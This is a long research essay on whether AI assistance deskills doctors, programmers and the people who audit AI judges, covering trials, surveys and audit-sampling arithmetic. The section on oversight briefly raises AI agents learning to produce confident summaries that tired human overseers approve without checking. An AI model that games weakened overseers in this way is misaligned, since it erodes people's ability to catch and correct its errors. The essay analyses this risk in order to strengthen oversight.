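Pedersen and colleagues found that AI helped only the less experienced doctors, and only while it was on. They had expected it to help the experienced doctors too, and the benefit to last. Neither group was measurably better or worse after AI than before it (odds ratio 1.03 for the less experienced doctors and 0.93 for the experienced ones). These ratios allow for which doctor did each procedure, but not for differences between the patients.

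This trial is the best evidence so far against lasting deskilling in colonoscopy, but it doesn't rule out some. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a loss of skill limited to finding those. The last phase lasted months, so a dip of a few weeks would largely have been averaged out.

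The experienced doctors may also have paid too little attention to the AI to become dependent on it. It didn't improve their results, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some were reluctant to use it effectively. Some doctors found its sound alerts disturbing, and false alarms could be tiring. The Polish doctors may have relied on their AI more heavily, although nobody measured that.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the Polish one to timing. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, when its influence should have been strongest, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, a loss of skill might appear while doctors are using AI and fade after they stop.

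A study of lung scans seems to show that doctors do judge worse on their own after working with AI. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, used 980 chest CT scans that three senior radiologists had read before their hospital had AI. The radiologists then used AI for about 26 months to look for nodules, small spots in the lung that are occasionally early cancers. When they stopped, each reread their own old scans without AI, then reread them again after three months of working without it.

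In the original reports, the radiologists had recorded at least one nodule in 37.8% of the scans. Just after they stopped using AI, they recorded one in 26.5%, a drop of 110 scans. Three months later the figure was 43.2%. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 millimetres or less.

The scans were identical each time, so a change in the patients can't explain the fall from 37.8% to 26.5%, which is an advantage over the Polish study. But the two figures come from different kinds of reading. The original reports were routine clinical work, and a patient's treatment might have depended on them. The rereadings were for research and used only the images. A radiologist might mention a 4-millimetre nodule to a patient's doctor but not bother to record it in a research exercise.

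The rise from 26.5% to 43.2% is a fairer comparison, because both readings were for research. Still, the radiologists had seen the same scans three months earlier and may have remembered some of them, or tried harder the second time. Regaining what they had lost should only have returned the figure to about 37.8%, so something else must have pushed it well past that. Perhaps the radiologists had become more willing to report doubtful spots, or two years of working with AI had taught them to look for tiny ones. The same cause may also explain part of the apparent recovery.

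The researchers also did not establish which nodules were really there. They measured how often radiologists reported a nodule, and a radiologist who reports more may be finding more real nodules or raising more false alarms. The changes were highly statistically significant across 980 scans, but only three radiologists read those scans, and their habits may not be typical.

### Lost knowledge or a changed habit of attention?

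A doctor can miss a growth because they no longer recognise it or because they didn't look at it properly. An expert should lose the ability to recognise growths only slowly and need retraining to regain it, whereas a habit of looking less carefully could form within weeks and wear off with ordinary practice.

If the Polish drop was real, lost knowledge is a poor explanation for it. The 734 procedures with AI average about 39 per doctor. Someone with 27 years of experience doesn't forget what an adenoma looks like after a few dozen procedures with AI, especially while doing nearly half of their procedures without it. The experiments on forgetting tested skills that people had rarely or never used in the meantime.

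There is some direct evidence that AI changes how people examine images. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which people's eyes travelled less far across the image when AI was marking polyps. They also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. Because the people in both experiments had AI or expected it, the findings don't show that the habit carries over when people know the AI is off, as it would have to in order to explain the Polish result.

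A change in attention explains the lung scan results better than lost knowledge does. Small nodules are easy to overlook in a quick search, but a senior radiologist will usually recognise one when it is pointed out. The radiologists' recovery within three months also suggests that they still had the knowledge. They presumably kept reading chest scans without AI during those months, so the recovery probably came from renewed practice rather than from time alone.

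van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more benign version of the same idea. They call it skill reallocation: when a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors spend less effort on spotting and more on other things, such as exposing every fold of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They don't regard this as harmful in itself, provided that hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. It may well happen, but the Polish figures don't show it. Doctors who were exposing more of the bowel should have found more adenomas on the days with AI than they had found unaided in the autumn, and they found fewer.

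Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. Such a trial could also test whether doctors had lost knowledge or whether their attention had changed. Before and after a period of using AI, doctors could be shown some images with an arrow pointing to a growth and others with no arrow. Doctors who had lost knowledge would do worse on both kinds of image, while those whose attention had changed would do worse only when they had to find the growth themselves.

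Switching off an AI judge should end automation bias at once, but a habit of attention could persist for weeks before fading. A test given too early could therefore mistake that habit for deskilling. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on the first day without AI might conclude that they had lost the skill and pay for retraining, when a few months of normal work would have been enough.

A dip of that length would inconvenience people taking judgment back from AI but wouldn't stop them. It is a bigger problem for audits, because a radiologist who spends one day a month checking the AI's readings has just spent weeks working with AI and may bring habits from that work. The Polish doctors had AI-free days throughout, so if the drop there was real, those days did not prevent it. In that case, an occasional day of practice might maintain people's knowledge but not how carefully they look.

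### Doctors who are still learning

The Polish endoscopists and the three radiologists had learned their work long before they used AI, so they had a skill to return to, which trainees may not have. The studies that describe AI as improving young doctors' skill mostly measure something other than skill.

In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight trainee radiologists score the severity of lung damage in chest X-rays of Covid patients. Each trainee scored 50 images without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with the AI's scores always on the screen. With the scores always on the screen, the trainees made smaller errors than without AI and agreed with one another more, with agreement rising from 0.67 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also tended not to follow the AI when it was badly wrong. Savardi and colleagues did not test whether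 the trainees scored better without AI afterwards.

The same problem affects a study of junior radiologists at two Beijing hospitals. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) reports that at one hospital, the share of nodules that juniors missed fell from 7.06% in the first year with AI to 4.07% in the third. But the juniors had AI throughout, and the study counted a nodule as missed when a senior radiologist added it to the junior's report. The seniors could also see the AI's findings, so juniors and seniors might have agreed more over time because both were following the same software.

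Experiments that use AI as a training aid and then test what people have learned give better evidence that it can teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Afterwards, those who had studied alone averaged 38 out of 100, those who had studied with AI 52, and those taught in person by an expert 54. With only about four trainees in each group, the similar scores for AI and expert teaching are weak evidence that the two work equally well, but both groups scored far higher than the trainees who studied alone. A larger trial on thyroid nodules, run in several hospitals, found that trainees with 18 months of AI-assisted training were more accurate than those with conventional training.

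Results with medical students are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, describes one study in which students who trained with AI got better at spotting hip fractures, especially if they had started out weak. In another study, on chest X-rays, AI made no significant difference. Students in the hip study practised on 100 cases and had to judge only whether the hip was broken. Those in the chest study practised on only 15 cases, and a chest X-ray can show many different problems.

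These experiments don't conflict with the worry about never-skilling, because the trainees in them were using AI to learn from cases. A trainee in a busy department has a queue to get through, and the AI's answer is a reason to move on to the next case. Software that helps trainees learn in the classroom could plausibly prevent them from learning on the ward.

The Norwegian trial comes closest to testing the situation on the ward. Its seven less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI but lost that gain when the AI was removed. Counting each doctor equally, their average detection rate was 31.8% before AI and 30.1% after it. The rate across all their procedures rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the doctors who found the most polyps did a larger share of the procedures in the last phase. On average, about 17 months separated the doctors' first-phase and last-phase procedures, yet they showed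 no measurable improvement from the extra experience. AI may have held back their learning. The lack of improvement could also be normal, since Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 procedures. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, which is too few to say much about any of those three.

Even these doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, and Okumura and colleagues left out patients whom novices had examined. Evidence is also lacking in other kinds of imaging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound operators, found no direct evidence that they do or don't lose skill by using AI. To find out whether AI stops beginners from learning to judge cases, hospitals would have to train some in departments where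 AI reads every case and others in departments where it doesn't, then test them all with the AI off.

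## Are people who supervise AI systems keeping the skill to judge them?

Hospitals have begun to test doctors with the AI switched off. People who judge AI systems for a living, such as contractors who rate chatbot answers and engineers who review AI-written code, seem to face fewer such tests. Researchers have asked engineers whether they feel rusty, and quizzed programmers and students minutes after they used AI, but none of these studies measured AI evaluators' judging skill before and after they handed judging work to AI.

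### How much judging do people still do?

AI developers have long paid people to compare or score a model's answers. In the standard method, a second model learns to predict those scores and then scores far more answers than people could read. A newer method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces most human scores with an AI judge's. Mitchell and colleagues describe an economic shift towards this method, but they don't say how far it has gone.

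Even so, many people still do this work. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models. An estimate in The Nation (2025) put the number of Google's contractors doing this work at up to 12,000. But head counts don't measure the share of verdicts that people give. If AI judges now grade a thousand times as many answers as people ever did, people would do only a tiny part of the judging even if there were as many human raters as before.

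The work is also changing. On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. A computer can test whether a program works by running it, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on criteria written by professionals. An AI judge can then apply those criteria to any number of answers.

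Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement on a small scale in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They turned the requirements for a simple website into 15 rules, and two of the researchers scored 20 students' sites by hand. An AI judge, whose scores agreed almost perfectly with those of one of the two researchers, scored the work of all 54 students. It also scored a second task against 12 new rules.

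Professionals who write criteria keep thinking about quality, but they are practicing a different skill from judging individual pieces of work. A lawyer can list what a good contract needs without practicing how to notice which clause a particular contract lacks.

Some of the ratings still assigned to people may also come from AI. 404 Media reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. A company that counts its raters, or even their ratings, may therefore overestimate how much practice people are getting.

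The practice they do get may teach them little. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that 87% regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task thought it was often too short for accurate work.

In the same survey, 36% of the workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's. They are right in one sense, because the standard method uses raters' scores to build a model that scores answers in their place. But a survey of workers' beliefs can't show whether companies have dismissed raters because an AI judge could do their work. The main character of the Chinese article had already lost her job as a content-marketing writer to AI when she took paid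 work as a rater, training models.

### What Anthropic's engineers say about their own skills

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about working with its model, Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in an average of 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work, so most were still checking much of what Claude produced.

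Some engineers worried about losing the skills they need to check Claude's work. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well means supervising it, and supervising it takes coding skills that may fade if Claude does the coding. One engineer worried more about becoming unable to use AI safely than about becoming unable to work without it. Another said that people who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of documentation and code that doesn't help them solve it, but they learn how the whole system works. They don't learn this, the engineer said, when Claude goes straight to the problem.

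Some flaws in an AI's work are visible only to an experienced reviewer. For example, a security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest.

Other engineers were unconcerned. One said their skills were certainly atrophying but could come back if they were ever needed. Another thought "getting rusty" was the wrong way to see it, because coding would never go back to how it was. Some occasionally solved a problem without Claude to stay sharp, even when they knew Claude could solve it.

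These findings are all self-reported, and nobody tested the engineers with Claude switched off. Their answers weren't anonymous, and they work for the company that sells Claude. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, so people with strong views are probably overrepresented. The answers could understate or overstate the loss of skill. Engineers may overrate their skills, as airline pilots have done, while an engineer who feels rusty may only have become slower at remembering commands.

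The interviews also show that engineers were using Claude to work outside their specialities, which meant supervising work they had never learned to do. This problem can arise without anyone losing a skill. One engineer who normally wrote server-side software had built a complex user interface that they couldn't have built alone. An expert in user interfaces could presumably find faults in it that this engineer can't.

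### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested programmers' skills rather than asking about them. They had 52 software engineers, mostly junior, learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that handle several tasks at once. All used Python at least weekly, and none was familiar with Trio. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. Half had an AI assistant that would produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, having known in advance that there would be one.

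The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which is much of what a reviewer does. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People without AI ran into more errors, including errors in using Trio, and Anthropic's summary of the trial suggests that they got better at debugging by fixing them.

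In the AI group, scores depended heavily on how people used the assistant. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 people into six patterns of use.

| How they used the AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
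| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The other 12 averaged about 69%, slightly better than the group without AI. But people chose their own way of working, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so the result doesn't establish that AI does no harm when people ask it for explanations. The researchers also divided the patterns into low-scoring and high-scoring ones after seeing the scores, which guarantees a gap between the two halves. The first and fourth rows make the most intriguing comparison, because both groups got their code from the AI and differed mainly in whether they asked about it afterwards. However, one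 group had four people and the other had two, so the effect of asking would have to be tested in another trial.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but doubts that they learn less overall, because programmers who work faster get through more tasks. If quiz scores measure learning, the trial's AI group learned roughly three quarters as much per task (50 ÷ 67), so they would have to complete about a third more tasks in the same time to catch up. They worked only about 9% faster. But half of them spent most of their time retyping the AI's code, and Goedecke calculates that the rest were 25% faster, which is much closer to the speed they would need. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, already an old model at the time, and a better one would probably have saved more time.

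But doing more tasks helps only if they exercise the missing skill. A programmer who has AI fix every error gets no more debugging practice by finishing twice as many programs.

The trial is evidence about never-skilling, since nobody lost anything they had already known. It covered only one library. It also tested people within minutes, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work.

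In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students who used a coding agent were closer to the position of reviewers, because the agent edited their code directly and showed them each change to accept or reject. The other students had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both groups built a variant of noughts and crosses. The agent group finished faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Seeing every change before it went in taught them less than writing the code would have. Students who accepted changes automatically tended to understand less.

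The one exception was that the agent group was not clearly worse at predicting how the website would behave if someone changed a piece of its code. That task is arguably the closest to a reviewer's job, so the result is less worrying for reviewers than the overall score suggests. When the students had to extend their websites without the agent, the agent group did slightly better because they started from better code, but they did worse once that difference was taken into account.

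Balepur and colleagues also found that students' prior knowledge of web programming predicted how well they understood their code in both groups, but predicted the quality of the code only in the chatbot group. With the agent, weak students handed in work as good as strong students', so an employer who looked only at the finished work couldn't have told them apart. In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026), a hiring manager at Anthropic, describes ending coding interviews in October 2026 because Claude had become better at the exercises and the results were no longer useful for assessing candidates. That may be sensible hiring, but coding interviews were also one of the few times a company measured anyone's unaided performance.

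### Less able, or quicker to give up?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments on what people do when they lose access to AI. Participants recruited online solved fraction problems or answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which was later removed without warning. Everyone was then given three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

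The table shows how people did on those last three problems, with the AI group's figure first. The final column is the share solved divided by the share not skipped.

| Experiment | People | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 0.57 vs 0.74 | 0.20 vs 0.11 | 0.71 vs 0.83 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 0.71 vs 0.77 | 0.10 vs 0.07 | 0.79 vs 0.83 |
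| Reading | 168 | 0.76 vs 0.89 | 0.08 vs 0.01 | 0.83 vs 0.90 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, and the AI helped weak participants reach that number. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test taken without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

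Skipping accounts for between 30% and 45% of the gap in each experiment. The rest may be because the AI group tried less hard on the problems they did attempt, or because they had missed a warm-up, since the other group had just worked through between 5 and 12 problems on their own. Lost skill doesn't explain it, because people don't forget how to read in a quarter of an hour.

As in the Trio trial, how people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. People again chose how to use the AI, although the groups had scored similarly on the initial test.

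A person who could have solved a problem but skipped it still has the skill, so lower persistence shouldn't count as deskilling, though it does lower unaided performance. In an audit, someone who doesn't bother to open the refund policy will pass the same wrong answers as someone who has forgotten how to use it, but the remedies differ. Paying people for correct answers might close the gap if the cause is lack of effort, but would do little if they had lost the ability. Liu and colleagues didn't try this. They also tested people immediately, so we don't know whether the effect lasts ten minutes or builds up over years of daily use.

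### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their position paper that supervising AI agents weakens people's skill at judging them. A supervisor has to follow a long stream of plans and actions, foresee what might go wrong and approve steps, often while doing their own work. People tire of approving and start to skim, or trust a plan because it reads well. Since the agent does most of the thinking, they also get less practice at weighing evidence and noticing faults, and beginners may never learn. If developers then train agents on people's approvals, the agents may get better at producing confident summaries that a tired person will accept.

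"Degrades" here covers tiredness, which passes after a rest, automation bias, such as trusting a fluent plan, and loss of practice. Only loss of practice would leave someone less able to judge next month, and there is little evidence of this for agents in particular. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that the effects are overstated by citing people's own accounts of losing focus and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether anyone has become worse at judging an agent's work.

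Overseeing an agent could be good practice if the overseer works out whether each step is right. The skill will probably fade when supervision turns into clicking "approve". Mitchell and colleagues seem to assume this in their own remedies. One has people record their decision before they see the agent's, and another plants known errors in the agent's output to see whether people notice. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that oversight, as companies now arrange it, gives people too little practice.

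Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility, and it works only if people's approvals are used in training. A shift to AI feedback would therefore weaken the loop, but it would also remove people's corrections.

### Where will the next expert judges come from?

Even if today's reviewers keep their skill, someone will have to replace them. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company was hiring more highly experienced people than before because "the returns on intuition are much greater". The headline goes further than Clark's quoted words. Rieseberg, also at Anthropic, sees a huge opportunity for junior engineers, because their impact now depends less on years spent learning frameworks and libraries. Both could be right, since a junior engineer with Claude may produce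 a great deal without acquiring the intuition Clark is hiring for. But these are two people's impressions of one company, given without hiring figures.

Juniors who do get hired may learn differently from their predecessors. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, most said that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. One expected never to become as good as programmers who grew up without AI. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues about syntax or choice of library, and instead asked about project conventions, business rules and architecture.

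This may be less of a loss than it sounds, because a reviewer needs to understand conventions and architecture more than syntax. One senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that juniors came with fewer questions but thought they now got better answers and learned faster. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher quoted in Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), is more pessimistic and thinks programmers without hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding well at all. None of these studies has yet followed juniors for long enough to show who is right.

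A shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose a field has 1,000 expert reviewers, training one takes eight years, and each then works for 25. About 40 retire every year and 40 newly trained people replace them. If employers halve their intake of juniors today, the number of experts stays the same for eight years, then falls by 20 a year and reaches 900 in year 13. If employers notice then and restore the old intake, the first extra experts arrive in year 21, when 740 are left.

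AI companies also depend on training that other employers paid for. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes how AI companies hire journalists to judge whether text is clear, accurate and well structured, which the journalists learned to do in newsrooms. If AI takes over the routine work that young reporters learn from, AI companies will eventually have fewer people to hire as judges, the same problem that Bainbridge predicted in automated plants.

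### How much of the problem is outpacing?

Even reviewers who have lost no skill could find that their cases have become too hard or too numerous to judge, and practice would do little to help them. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the job has changed. People once checked a single prediction or risk score. With language models, they had to check long answers, often with no single correct version. With agents, they have to follow many steps that go by faster than anyone can read, sometimes from several agents at once. One of their replies to the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines is that agents are improving too quickly.

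Anthropic's staff study also includes usage records, which show that people stepped in less often as the work got harder. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that the company's coding agent took without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. The average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the estimated difficulty of the tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The agent may simply have needed less intervention, so these figures alone don't show that people were failing to keep up.

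The volume of work is a clearer sign of strain. When Anthropic's engineers adopted the coding agent, the number of code changes each completed per day rose by 67%. If total review time stayed the same, each change got 40% less of it. A reviewer who misses a fault for lack of time needs fewer changes to review or more colleagues to share them with. Practising by coding without AI would not help and would lengthen the review queue.

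The experiments on skill used material that a competent person can master, such as fractions, a simple game and a Python library, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from work outpacing the reviewers. A company could find out by testing reviewers who had stayed in practice and reviewers who hadn't on two sets of cases with known answers, one from before the AI judge took over and one from the company's current work. If the out-of-practice reviewers did worse on the old cases, that would be evidence of deskilling. If even the practised reviewers failed on the new cases, the work would have outpaced them.

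The answer probably depends on the work. Anthropic's engineers preferred to give Claude tasks that were much easier to check than to do, and for those a program's tests may catch faults that its reviewer can't. The chatbot company has no such test for confident answers about refunds. But its customers presumably ask much the same questions as they did two years ago, so outpacing probably doesn't explain its trouble, and practice should help. Practice would help much less in a job that one Anthropic engineer foresaw, which involves being responsible for the work of 100 Claudes.

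## What happens to an audit when the auditors get worse?

The third link in the argument is that if people lose judging skill, their audits of the AI judge get worse. Epidemiologists worked out in the 1970s how to estimate how common a disease is from an unreliable test, and the same arithmetic applies to an unreliable human auditor. But it requires a standard for the right answer, and for most AI judges that standard is human judgment.

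### Why do people's verdicts count as the right answer?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that people can tell whether a chatbot's answer is correct, and they treat the human verdict as the truth. This is defensible because whether an answer is helpful or rude depends on how people receive it. A diagnosis is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, but an expert's opinion is often the best evidence available at the time. Human verdicts are expensive, however, so organisations tend to collect few of them. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a price of up to $500 an hour for expert oncologists.

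*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes a typical check of an AI judge. An expert labelled 320 chatbot responses that the AI judge had also labelled, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of them. On one of the main labels, agreement was 0.52 between the AI judge and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the AI judge did about as well as a second expert, but neither figure is high.

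Critics think human labels are a poor standard. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that people agreed with one another only 63% and 66% of the time in two well-known datasets. They propose testing AI judges for consistency instead. A judge should prefer the same answer regardless of the order in which the two answers appear, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. The best AI judges were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, and people did worse, at about a third.

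Measuring a judge's consistency requires no human labels, but a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would pass both tests perfectly. To show that their scores track accuracy, Feng and colleagues compared them with a benchmark whose right answers came from people, and found a correlation of about 0.8. Their method therefore reduces the need for human judging but doesn't remove it.

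Other critics object to how researchers collect the labels. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025) found that studies using the same set of human-scored summaries gave their AI judges different definitions of "fluency", and one gave none. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, 2025) argue that many items have more than one reasonable rating. When they compared five AI judges of toxic comments, the judge they chose using the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing for several reasonable ratings.

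High agreement between an AI judge and human raters can also mislead. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, an AI judge's scores correlated more strongly with human raters' scores than the raters' scores did with one another. But the judge overrated the best systems and underrated the worst, which strengthened the correlation.

These are good reasons to distrust a single hurried human label. But most of the remedies, such as clearer definitions and several ratings per item, need more careful human judging, which is hard to get from people who are out of practice.

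### How many cases does a worse auditor need?

Suppose there is a right answer and an auditor flags the verdicts that seem wrong. The auditor's sensitivity is the share of wrong verdicts they flag, and their specificity is the share of sound verdicts they correctly pass. The flagged verdicts include both real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

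Solving this for the error rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

true error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator measures how much better than chance the auditor is. It is 1 for a perfect auditor and 0 for one who flags sound verdicts as often as wrong ones.

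It also determines how many cases the audit needs. In a random sample of n cases, the flagged rate f has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of √(f(1 − f)/n). Since the correction divides by the denominator, it divides the standard error by it too. If J is the denominator and s is the standard error the organisation wants, then:

n = f(1 − f) / (J² × s²)

Halving J therefore quadruples the sample, even before counting the extra false alarms, which raise f(1 − f) as well.

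Suppose an AI judge errs in 2% of cases and an organisation wants to estimate that rate with a standard error of half a percentage point. Each row of the table assumes that the auditors' sensitivity and specificity are equal and that the organisation knows them exactly.

| Auditors' sensitivity and specificity | Verdicts flagged | Flagged verdicts that are real errors | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
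| 100% | 2% | 100% | about 800 |
| 95% | 6.8% | 28% | about 3,100 |
| 85% | 16.4% | 10% | about 11,200 |
| 75% | 26% | 6% | about 30,800 |
| 60% | 40.4% | 3% | about 241,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 2% | no number is enough |

At 50% accuracy, the auditors do no better than chance. They would flag half of the verdicts whether the AI judge was always right or always wrong, so auditing more cases would add no information.

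If the auditors' accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, the audit takes about ten times as long. At a minute per case, one person's work grows from 52 hours to 513, or about 13 full-time weeks. A large company could afford that. Finding out what the AI judge gets wrong would be harder, because the auditors would flag about 8,000 of the 30,800 verdicts as wrong, and only about 460 of those would be real errors.

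Having three auditors vote on each case doesn't save work. If each is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. The audit then needs only about 12,000 cases, but three people must read each one, for a total of about 36,000 readings.

When errors are rare, false alarms increase the number of cases an audit needs more than misses do. The audit needs about 4,900 cases if auditors still pass 95% of sound verdicts but catch only 75% of wrong ones, and about 15,900 if they catch 95% of wrong verdicts but pass only 75% of sound ones. Out-of-practice auditors who become nervous and flag anything unfamiliar therefore add more to the number of cases needed than those who become a little careless.

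### Who checks the auditors?

The organisation has to estimate its auditors' accuracy from cases with known answers, which adds uncertainty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example from a study in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having measured the test's specificity on only 32 people without HIV.

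In the illustration, their formula implies that auditors with 95% specificity would need to judge about 2,250 verdicts known to be sound just to keep this second source of error down to half a percentage point. With 75% specificity, they would need about 28,800. Somebody has to establish that those verdicts are sound, and if all the organisation's judges are out of practice, it may have nobody who can.

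An old measurement of the auditors' accuracy can be worse than none. Suppose they once scored 95% and have since slipped to 75% without anyone testing them again. They flag 26% of verdicts, and the correction, using the old figure, puts the AI judge's error rate at 23% when it is really 2%. The organisation would at least notice that something was wrong. If the auditors had become too lenient, the formula could give a negative error rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results to zero. In an audit, a negative result should be a warning that the assumed accuracy is wrong.

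A checker's accuracy also depends on what it is checking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used AI judges as the imperfect checkers to grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler measured a judge's accuracy on one model's answers and applied the result to both models, one comparison ranked the worse model first with high confidence. The same could happen to a company that tested its auditors on last year's AI judge and used the result to decide whether this year's was better.

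### Auditors who miss what the AI misses

So far, a less accurate auditor has made the audit noisier and more expensive. The organisation is in more danger when auditors make the same mistakes as the AI judge, because the audit can then miss those mistakes.

Suppose auditors can see the AI judge's verdict and reasons, and usually defer to them. They flag 10% of wrong verdicts and 1% of sound ones. If the AI's error rate rises from 2% to 10%, the share of verdicts they flag rises only from 1.2% to 1.9%, so a manager watching that share would hardly see a change. The correction could still recover the true error rate, but only if it uses the auditors' accuracy when they can see the AI's verdict. Testing them with the AI switched off would give the wrong figures, because the same people might then score 95%.

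Radiologists do defer to AI in experiments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each looked, using standard categories. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

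| Radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls probably overstate the harm, because the correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists reach 80%. Sánchez's review also notes that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than real systems are, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings.

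*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a British experiment in which ten breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less intensively when using the AI.

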